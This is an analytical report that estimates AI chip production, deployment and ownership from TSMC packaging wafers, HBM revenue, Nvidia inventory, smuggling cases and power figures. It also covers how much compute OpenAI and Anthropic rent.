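TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs that it cuts into dies. It reports its revenue from each manufacturing process, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to estimate the number of wafers, as described in the *Methodology* for its component data. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000.

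TSMC doesn't publish wafer figures for CoWoS, a process in which many packages share one wafer. Epoch AI uses press and analyst estimates of how many wafers TSMC could package per month at the end of 2024 (35,000–40,000) and 2025 (65,000–75,000), and assumes steady growth in between. This gives roughly 640,000 wafers for 2025.

Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. If a supplier sells $2 billion of HBM in a quarter and has a fifth of the market, the whole market is $10 billion. Epoch AI then checks its quarterly estimates against Micron's statements that the market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

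### How much did the chips need?

Epoch AI starts from its own estimates of chips sold, which for Nvidia come from revenue and prices. It assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so it assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory for one quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

Epoch AI also adds chips that the factories had made but the chipmaker hadn't sold. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished products and $8.8 billion of partly finished ones, valued at production cost. Epoch AI estimates how much of this inventory is AI chips and divides that amount by the production cost of each chip. Partners hold the unfinished chips for Google and Amazon, so Epoch AI instead projects those two companies' production into early 2026.

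The conversion from chips to components is then simple:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Both formulas include the packaging yield, which is the fraction of packages that work, because a failed package also destroys the memory inside it. The formula for processor wafers includes it for the same reason, along with the fraction of dies that work.

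Epoch AI finds that the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and 90% of the world's HBM, but only about 10% of advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory supply therefore put useful limits on estimates of the number of AI chips. Processor wafer output is a poor guide, because most of those wafers go into phones, PCs and other products.

### Counting Blackwells from wafers

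The same formula can run in the other direction, from wafers to chips, without any chip prices. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note, estimate that TSMC packaged 390,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2025, all with CoWoS-L, the version that Blackwell uses. They count 14 B300s per wafer, and the B200 has a similar two-die package. Epoch AI puts the packaging yield for the B200 between 65% and 95%. With a yield of 80%, the calculation is

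390,000 × 14 × 0.80 ≈ 4.4 million Blackwells

The ends of the yield range give 3.5 million and 5.2 million.

Chips that entered packaging in 2025 would have gone on sale between about March 2025 and February 2026. Huang counted 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, of which about 500,000 were sold before March. Subtracting those and adding the revenue method's estimate of about 1.6 million for the next four months gives 4.1 million. The two counts agree well, though the wide range of yields makes agreement more likely. Chan and colleagues also don't state whether their figure of 14 already allows for failed packages. If it does, TSMC made 5.5 million Blackwells, a third more than Nvidia sold.

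The wafer count also confirms that the "6 million" on Huang's slide referred to dies. Six million complete GPUs would have required about 430,000 wafers to enter packaging by about the end of August 2025, even if every package had worked. TSMC packaged fewer wafers than that for Nvidia in the whole year.

Chan and colleagues' figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to 678,000 wafers for Nvidia. At 80% yield, the 4.6 million Blackwells sold by February 2026 used about 410,000 of them. The rest would make about 7.2 million Hoppers at 27 per wafer. The known Hoppers come to about 6.8 million: 4 million sold outside China, 1.4 million H20s sold in China and about 1.35 million unsold chips. Some H800s, which Huang's count leaves out, would bring the total closer to 7.2 million. But at a 65% yield the leftover wafers would make only 4.7 million Hoppers, and at 95% they would make 9 million. The wafer figures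 can therefore confirm little more than the rough size of the totals.

### How independent is the agreement?

Epoch AI compared its wafer estimates with those of analysts at JP Morgan. The table adds Morgan Stanley's, in thousands of CoWoS wafers:

| Designer | Year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2024 | 187 | 192 | 200 |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 377 | – | 425 |
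| AMD | 2024 | 49 | 45 | 40 |
| AMD | 2025 | 55 | 52 | 60 |
| Google (the banks count all of Broadcom) | 2024 | 51 | 70 | 68 |
| Google (the banks count all of Broadcom) | 2025 | 81 | 96 | 85 |

Morgan Stanley's estimate of 425,000 wafers for Nvidia includes 35,000 that other companies packaged. Without them, it is only 3% above Epoch AI's figure. The largest disagreement is over Google in 2024, where both banks' estimates are at least a third higher than Epoch AI's. Broadcom's other customers may account for the difference, or Epoch AI may have counted too few TPUs that year.

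These matching estimates are only partly independent. Epoch AI's wafer figures start from its revenue-based chip counts, so a wrong price would make them wrong too. The banks calculate their wafer figures differently, but their analysts also know what Nvidia earns, and JP Morgan doesn't publish its method.

The comparison with capacity mainly rules out a large undercount. If the four designers used 87% of TSMC's capacity, they could have made at most about 15% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, unless the capacity estimate is too low or other firms packaged the extra chips. An overcount is harder to detect, because the model would show less spare capacity than there really was. Wafer data also can't explain why Epoch AI's revenue model gives about 460,000 fewer Blackwells than Huang announced. Those chips would need about 41,000 wafers, which is less than the gap between Epoch AI's and Morgan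 Stanley's wafer figures for Nvidia.

The result also depends on Epoch AI's assumptions. In another version of its calculation, the four designers used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity, not 87%. That version assumes that processor wafers are finished 16 weeks before a chip's sale, while the *Methodology* assumes 10 weeks and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12. Such choices matter most for single quarters, and Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more.

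The memory data did fit reports of Chinese stockpiling, a test that doesn't require exact chip counts. Epoch AI could not assign about 36% of the world's HBM, worth $2.65 billion, to any of the four designers for the last quarter of 2024. Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling HBM before US restrictions on selling it to China took effect that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million memory stacks to China in December alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion. The unassigned share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

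### Who booked TSMC's packaging lines in 2026?

Banks also forecast how many CoWoS wafers each customer will get. Chan and colleagues attribute their estimates to "Asian supply chain checks", which in practice means asking suppliers and contractors in the region. Morgan Stanley also does business with companies it covers, and it discloses this as a possible conflict of interest. These are its May 2026 forecasts for the main AI chips:

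| Chip | CoWoS wafers, 2026 | Chips per wafer | Implied chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 390,000 | 14 | 5.46 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | 260,000 | 8 | 2.08 million |
| Nvidia H200 | 75,000 | 27 | 2.03 million |
| Google TPUv7 (through Broadcom) | 145,000 | 16 | 2.32 million |
| Google TPUv8i (through Broadcom) | 80,000 | 12 | 0.96 million |
| Google TPUv8t (through MediaTek) | 40,000 | 20 | 0.80 million |
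| Amazon Trainium3 | 100,000 | 17 | 1.70 million |
| AMD MI400 | 65,000 | 10 | 0.65 million |

These forecasts fill two gaps in the financial evidence. Google now gets some of its TPUs through the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, so an estimate based on Broadcom's revenue would miss about a fifth of the TPUs in the table. The analysts also found that production of Amazon's Trainium2 ended in 2025. If they are right, all the Trainium chips being made this year are Trainium3s.

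A company's total wafer allocation overstates how many AI chips it makes, though. Of the 875,000 wafers that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to use in 2026, 150,000 are for CPUs, networking and other chips. AMD's server CPUs take 50,000 of its 130,000 wafers. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports a forecast that AMD will use 530,000 wafers in 2027, about half of them for CPUs.

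The forecasts also change a lot. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to use 535,000 wafers that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025). The bank now puts the figure at 425,000. Its forecast for 2026 rose from 595,000 in July 2025, as reported in SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025), to 875,000 ten months later. Later figures from Digital Citizen, whose industry totals match a Morgan Stanley forecast from June, imply about 750,000 for 2026.

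Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast of 1.1 million Trainium2s came close to what Amazon later disclosed. It assumed Amazon would use 30,000 wafers for them, or about 37 chips per wafer, plus 16,000 wafers for 180,000 Trainium3s. The bank now thinks Amazon used about 65,000 wafers in 2025. If those produced about 1.1 million chips, each wafer yielded about 17, the same number the bank uses for Trainium3. The forecast may have been close only because it assumed too few wafers and too many chips per wafer, and the two errors cancelled out.

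### Why packaged chips aren't delivered chips

Customers can give up wafers they have booked, so bookings may not match output. AMD and Broadcom had released some of their packaging capacity, according to a Morgan Stanley note reported by Wccftech. Bookings are a better guide to output when capacity is short, as it was this year. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

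Finished chips may not reach a customer. When the United States restricted H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory, or about 600,000–700,000 chips at the H20's production cost. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese buyers. These chips used packaging and memory but brought in no revenue at the time, so estimates based on components count them, unlike estimates based on revenue.

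Ordinary stock matters too. Subtracting the H200s from Nvidia's finished products in January 2026 leaves about $6.3 billion. If three-quarters of that was Blackwells costing $6,400 to $7,800 each to make, Nvidia had 600,000 to 750,000 unsold, or about two months' supply at the rate of late 2025.

The gap may be wider in 2026. Morgan Stanley's wafer figures imply 2 million H200s, worth about $50 billion at 2025 prices. But licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July quarter, or fewer than 35,000 chips. Unless other customers are still buying Hoppers in large numbers, Nvidia has either cancelled most of those wafers or built up a large stock. There may be a similar gap for Rubin. Nvidia had sold at most about 400,000 by late October, so reaching the 2 million implied by this year's wafers would require sales to rise very steeply over the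 following four months.

Taiwan requires its listed companies to publish their revenue every month, so even before Nvidia reports its quarter, figures from server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can show whether racks are shipping. These figures are hard to convert into chip counts because Foxconn also assembles phones, and because a server maker's revenue depends on who buys the GPUs. A server maker that buys them and resells them in a rack records their full price as revenue, while one that assembles a customer's own GPUs records little more than a fee. Switching from one arrangement to the other would change a company's revenue sharply without changing the number of chips.

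## How many of the sold chips are running, and how many went elsewhere?

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but probably only about 16 million were running. Most of the rest still needed a server, a power supply or a finished building. Smugglers had also taken chips to mainland China in breach of US export controls, most likely between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

### From sale to first day of work

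Nvidia books a sale when it delivers the chip, often to a server maker, so the final buyer may still have to wait for the server to be built and then installed. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't correct for either delay, so they may overstate how many chips a hyperscaler has received by the end of a quarter.

CoreWeave's detailed investor reports provide the best evidence on the length of the lag. In May 2025 the company described a "~3 month installation time" between receiving hardware and earning money from it. The launch dates of Nvidia's Blackwell chips are consistent with this. Nvidia first booked substantial Blackwell revenue in the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave offered Blackwell GB200 racks to customers in February 2025.

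By the end of 2025 CoreWeave said it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells "within weeks", counting from the day it got access to the data centre rather than the day the chips arrived. It had reported delays the quarter before, so some chips may have sat idle for much longer before a building was ready.

Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave's lag between buying chips and running them shrank from a full quarter to about five weeks during 2025, mainly because idle chips are expensive. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the last quarter of the year, enough for roughly 120,000 Blackwells. Buying those chips three months early would have tied up about $4 billion.

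The choice of lag changes the world total a great deal. Epoch AI gives figures for lags of one and two quarters, and the five-week row below assumes that sales were steady within the last quarter:

| Lag between sale and first use | H100e running at the end of 2025 | Share of sold chips not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 0% |
| Five weeks | about 18 million | about 8% |
| One quarter | about 16 million | 20% |
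| Two quarters | about 12 million | 40% |

The effect is this large because the stock tripled in 2025, so much of it was only a few months old. If the stock had grown 20% that year, a one-quarter lag would have left less than 5% of chips idle.

A one-quarter lag before chips are running is a sensible middle case. Five weeks leaves little time for a server maker to build and deliver a rack, and CoreWeave's main business is getting chips running quickly. With a one-quarter lag, about 4 million of the 5 million H100e that Google owned would have been running.

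### Unsold and worn-out chips

Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. The 20 million excludes this stock because Nvidia hadn't sold it, so subtracting it would undercount the chips sold. Epoch AI compares the inventory to about 30% of a quarter's sales, but this understates the number of chips, because Nvidia values inventory at production cost, roughly a quarter of the sale price. The unsold H200s and Blackwells alone probably came to 2.2–2.6 million H100e.

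Retired chips are a much smaller problem. The 20 million is a cumulative total, so it still includes chips that their owners have scrapped. But the oldest chips are the weakest. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e, so removing a million scrapped A100s would lower the total by less than 2%. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023 but will retire nothing in 2026, because demand for older GPUs is still strong. Retirement will matter more when owners start scrapping Hoppers. The first large batches are now three years old, the low end of a chip's likely working life.

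### What Chinese companies bought officially

Nvidia's official sales to Chinese customers, about 400,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, consist mostly of weakened chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter about China and technology, uses Epoch AI's data to break down legal purchases by chip:

| Chip | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
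| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is almost 2 million chips but only about 460,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). H20s make up three-quarters of the chips and about half of the computing power. H100e understates the H20's usefulness for inference, because Nvidia cut the chip's processing speed but gave it fast memory.

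Official sales have added few chips since then. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have been delivered to mainland China since Washington began to allow such deliveries in December 2025.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips from both their diversion out of legitimate supply chains and their resale. The diversion estimate starts with twelve cases described in indictments and press investigations, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of these cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power.

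Epoch AI then allows for chips that never reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and that possibly none of the Megaspeed chips did. Counting three-quarters of the first and half of the second leaves about 190,000 H100e across all the cases. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate and that about 25% of smuggling has come to light:

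190,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of the width of that interval comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The same calculation gives 1.5 million at a rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that catching one repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

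The resale estimate starts with sellers inside China, where trading the chips is legal. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the middle values, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI adds about a fifth for buyers who arranged their own imports, and a few very large sellers raise the total further. For 2024 and 2025 combined, the median estimate is 700,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

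Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging their random draws, which gives a median of 660,000 H100e and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either method's own because high and low errors partly cancel in an average. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, but some of the same cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

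Two other estimates are lower. CNAS (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. The estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

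The median estimate is that smugglers brought more computing power into China in two years than Nvidia has officially sold there since 2022. At the low end of the estimated range, they brought in about a quarter less than Nvidia sold.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged several people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including co-founder Wally Liaw. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, though the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that arrived there, in April and May 2025. Grunewald describes a check based on electricity: the reported buyer, a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run the servers, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. A contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne,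 *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is more disputed. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited its data centres, it found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

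If Nvidia is right and none of these chips went to China, the diversion calculation above falls from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. But two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told *The Information* that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined, although Grunewald notes that the two counts may include some of the same chips.

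### What did late 2026 add?

Huang had long denied that smuggling was happening. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgement. The estimates already allowed for smuggling, so his statement doesn't change them.

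Customs records give a better idea of the scale of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the Supermicro case's average of about $31,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because two customs agencies can classify the same goods differently. This evidence covers only one route, but it doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors finding a particular smuggler.

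Searching for individual shipments finds far fewer diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, or a few hundred chips. It considers this almost certainly an undercount.

Enforcement cases also involve few chips compared with the median estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight GPUs, that would be about 7,300 chips.

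A suspected company may still get chips after Nvidia stops selling to it. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

### Whose totals does smuggling change?

Smuggling changes who has the chips but not the world total, because Nvidia recorded the sale of every smuggled chip before it was diverted.

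Smuggling should hardly affect the estimates for the hyperscalers. Smugglers seem to get their chips elsewhere, so Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia didn't mistakenly credit any smuggled chips to its largest customers. Even if Nvidia had credited all of the Supermicro servers to Microsoft, the estimate of 3.5 million H100e for Microsoft would be only about 4% too high.

Smuggling has a much larger effect on the remainder, the roughly 4.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips that nobody has fully divided among owners. Smuggled chips would make up about 15% of the remainder at Epoch AI's median estimate and more than a third at the top of its interval. Anyone who assumes that neoclouds own the whole remainder would therefore overestimate their holdings.

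A company's address doesn't reliably show who controls its chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both companies had Chinese owners.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also use restricted chips without importing them. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that such deals were then legal under US law. Google and Microsoft were also offering Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, according to Osawa and Holmes in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*.

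Ownership data credit these chips to the cloud company. ChinaTalk tried to count them by adding up known clusters, including a large one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia, and then multiplying to allow for clusters that nobody has reported. Rented chips turned out to be the largest source of computing power for Chinese companies, and also the most uncertain:

| Source | H100e (median) | Range | Where Epoch AI's ownership data put them |
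|---|---|---|---|
| Bought officially | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | A separate category |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | China (Huawei's chips only) |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | The cloud company that owns them |

By this count, Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e, but more than a third of that was counted in other companies' totals. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

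Whether chips were rented or smuggled also affects the smuggling estimate more than China's total. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. If the 50,000 missing chips were in its data centres all along, and it rented those to Chinese companies too, they would move from the smuggled row to the rented row and the total would stay the same.

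## How much compute do OpenAI and Anthropic rent?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was renting about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Together they had roughly 18% of the 16 million H100e probably running worldwide. Both labs own very little hardware, so chipmakers' sales figures don't show how many chips either one has. Estimators look instead at the power capacity the labs rent, how much they spend on it, and their contracts with cloud companies.

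### How much power does each chip need?

To turn megawatts into chips, an estimator needs to know how much power one chip takes up, including its share of the server, the network switches and other computing equipment. CoreWeave provides the best evidence, because it has published both its chips and its power. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. In 2024 it therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts:

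290,000,000 W ÷ 197,000 chips ≈ 1,472 W per chip

Nearly all of these chips were Hoppers, since CoreWeave didn't offer Blackwells until February 2025. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the equipment around the chip accounts for more than half of the total. Epoch AI checked the result against the specifications of a standard H100 server, which needs 1,275 watts per GPU. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives about 1,454 watts, 1% below the result. The calculation assumes that CoreWeave retired no chips in 2024 and that its megawatts mean IT power, which excludes cooling and other losses in the building.

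CoreWeave hasn't published GPU counts for 2025, so Epoch AI estimates the power of newer Nvidia chips from their servers, with the same 14% on top. The last column divides each chip's H100e by its power:

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,472 W | 1.00 | about 680 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,080 W | 2.53 | about 1,220 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,258 W | 2.53 | about 1,120 |
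| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750 |

A megawatt of B200s provides about 1.8 times as much compute as a megawatt of Hoppers, so anyone who converts megawatts into H100 equivalents must also estimate which chips are using the power.

### CoreWeave's 781,000 H100e

CoreWeave had 420, 470, 590 and 850 megawatts running at the ends of the four quarters of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the chips started work between five weeks and three months after Nvidia sold them. It then splits each quarter's new megawatts among the chip models according to that mix and the power each model needs. If Nvidia had sold equal numbers of H100s and B200s, for instance, the B200s would account for 59% of the power, and 100 new megawatts would power about 28,000 of each.

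This gives about 247,000 new chips in 2025 and 497,000 in total, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. CoreWeave had also bought roughly 70,000 H100e that were still waiting for power, which accounts for the 850,000 or so it owned. The interval is too narrow because it ignores the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix of chips from everyone else. If all of its new chips in 2025 had been Blackwells, it would have had about 820,000 H100e in operation.

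Epoch AI tested the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers pay for 80% of the hours. On those assumptions, the fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave earned. The match is encouraging but only a loose check, since renting out every hour at $1.60 would bring in as much as renting out 80% of them at $2.

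A second test uses Oracle's Abilene site, which Epoch AI estimates had 590 megawatts of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100e, 6% below the estimate. But the two ratios shouldn't be this similar, because Abilene uses Blackwells, which should provide at least 1,100 H100e per megawatt according to the table, while more than half of CoreWeave's fleet is Hoppers. Either Abilene had spare power in March, or a Blackwell needs closer to 2,900 watts than 2,080. This uncertainty also affects Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips, which uses almost the same power figures.

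CoreWeave has roughly doubled in size since then. It had over 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). If all the power it added in 2026 went to Blackwells, it had 1.7–1.8 million H100e. At the rental prices Epoch AI assumed for 2025, a fleet of this size would have earned about $3.9 billion that quarter. Its actual revenue was $3.66 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

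### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026) that the lab's computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI converts these figures much as it does CoreWeave's. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips in 2025 and reportedly rents them on multi-year contracts, so chips added in 2023 were still part of its fleet. Epoch AI therefore assigns each year's new power to the chips Nvidia was selling at about that time, allowing half a quarter to two quarters for them to start running. A longer assumed delay means fewer Blackwells and less computing power per gigawatt. In the middle case, OpenAI had about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025.

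The model also allows for errors in the published figures, which raises the median power from 1,900 to 1,950 megawatts. At about 890 H100e per megawatt, OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If Blackwells need as much power as the Abilene figures imply, the estimate would fall by about 15%, to roughly 1.5 million.

By this method, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, while its electrical power grew 9.5-fold. The 2023 figure is less certain, because the published 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Rounding alone could make the 2023 estimate wrong by a quarter, but it adds an error of less than 3% to the 2025 estimate.

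### Which gigawatt did OpenAI mean?

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data centre's total power, including cooling, to the power used by its IT equipment. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts was total power and the PUE was 1.3, 1.46 gigawatts was left for computing equipment, and OpenAI had about 1.3 million H100e. At a PUE of 1.7, it would have had about a million.

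Epoch AI gives this reading only a 10% chance. It argues that technology companies usually quote IT power, and that this reading implies surprisingly few chips. Checking the second argument requires independent evidence of how many chips OpenAI had, and the company's spending provides some.

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. An estimator can turn spending into chips with one formula:

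H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Estimating how many chips a lab rents at the end of a year requires its spending rate at that time, because a lab that keeps adding chips pays far more in December than in January. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's spending model gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for that date, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Together, these figures imply a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

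If OpenAI had only a million H100e, it would have been paying about $2.80 per H100e-hour. SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey found that Nvidia chips on three-year contracts rented for $1.30 to $1.60. OpenAI's gigawatts are therefore much more likely to be IT power.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. The gap would shrink if OpenAI's spending grew slowly in early 2025 and faster later, because its spending rate at the start of the year would then have been lower. That is plausible, since Abilene filled up late in the year. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate, which needs fewer assumptions.

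### Anthropic's compute, as estimated by a rival

Anthropic hasn't published its capacity. The main estimate for the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Because OpenAI was estimating from outside and had a motive to make its competitor look small, Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Converting Anthropic's power is also harder, because it rents Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI found that Google's and Nvidia's chips provide almost the same computing power per watt, so it only separates out Trainium2. It estimates that Trainium2s used about 52% of Anthropic's power, judging mainly from the size of Amazon's Project Rainier:

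(0.52 × 754 × 1.01) + (0.48 × 977) ≈ 865 H100e per megawatt

The 1.01 is a small correction for uncertainty about the Trainium2. Multiplying by the median power of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. The 52% share may well be too low, since Trainium2s would account for about 64% of Anthropic's power if it used all of the million or so that Epoch AI counts at the two Rainier sites. But using 64% would lower the estimate by only 3%. An error in the 1.4 gigawatts would change the estimate by the same percentage as the error.

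For the end of 2024 there is no power figure at all, so Epoch AI uses Anthropic's reported cloud spending, $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Steady growth between the two totals would put the spending rate at the end of 2024 at about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks that growth was probably concentrated later in 2025, which lowers the rate to $3.58 billion. It assumes a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, a little below what others paid for one-year H100 rentals in 2024, because Anthropic signs longer contracts and uses cheaper chips:

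$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. These estimates imply that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025, compared with 4.5-fold for OpenAI's. But Anthropic's 2024 figure is based on spending and its 2025 figure on power, so part of its apparent growth could be due to the change in method.

The table puts the estimates side by side, in H100e except for the first row:

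| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, published power | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| OpenAI, from power | 103,000 | 384,000 | 1.74 million |
| OpenAI, from spending | – | 506,000 | 1.64 million |
| Anthropic, from spending | – | 209,000 | – |
| Anthropic, from power | – | – | 1.19 million |

### Three-quarters of the power for 42% of the money

Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo puts its power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI lists several possible reasons for the gap but doesn't say how much each contributes.

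Differences in efficiency explain very little. Epoch AI's estimates give Anthropic's mixed fleet 865 H100e per megawatt and OpenAI's about 890.

Timing explains some of the difference. A lab that adds most of its chips in the autumn pays for only a few months of their use that year. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $12 billion. That is about half of OpenAI's rate at the end of 2025, rather than 42%.

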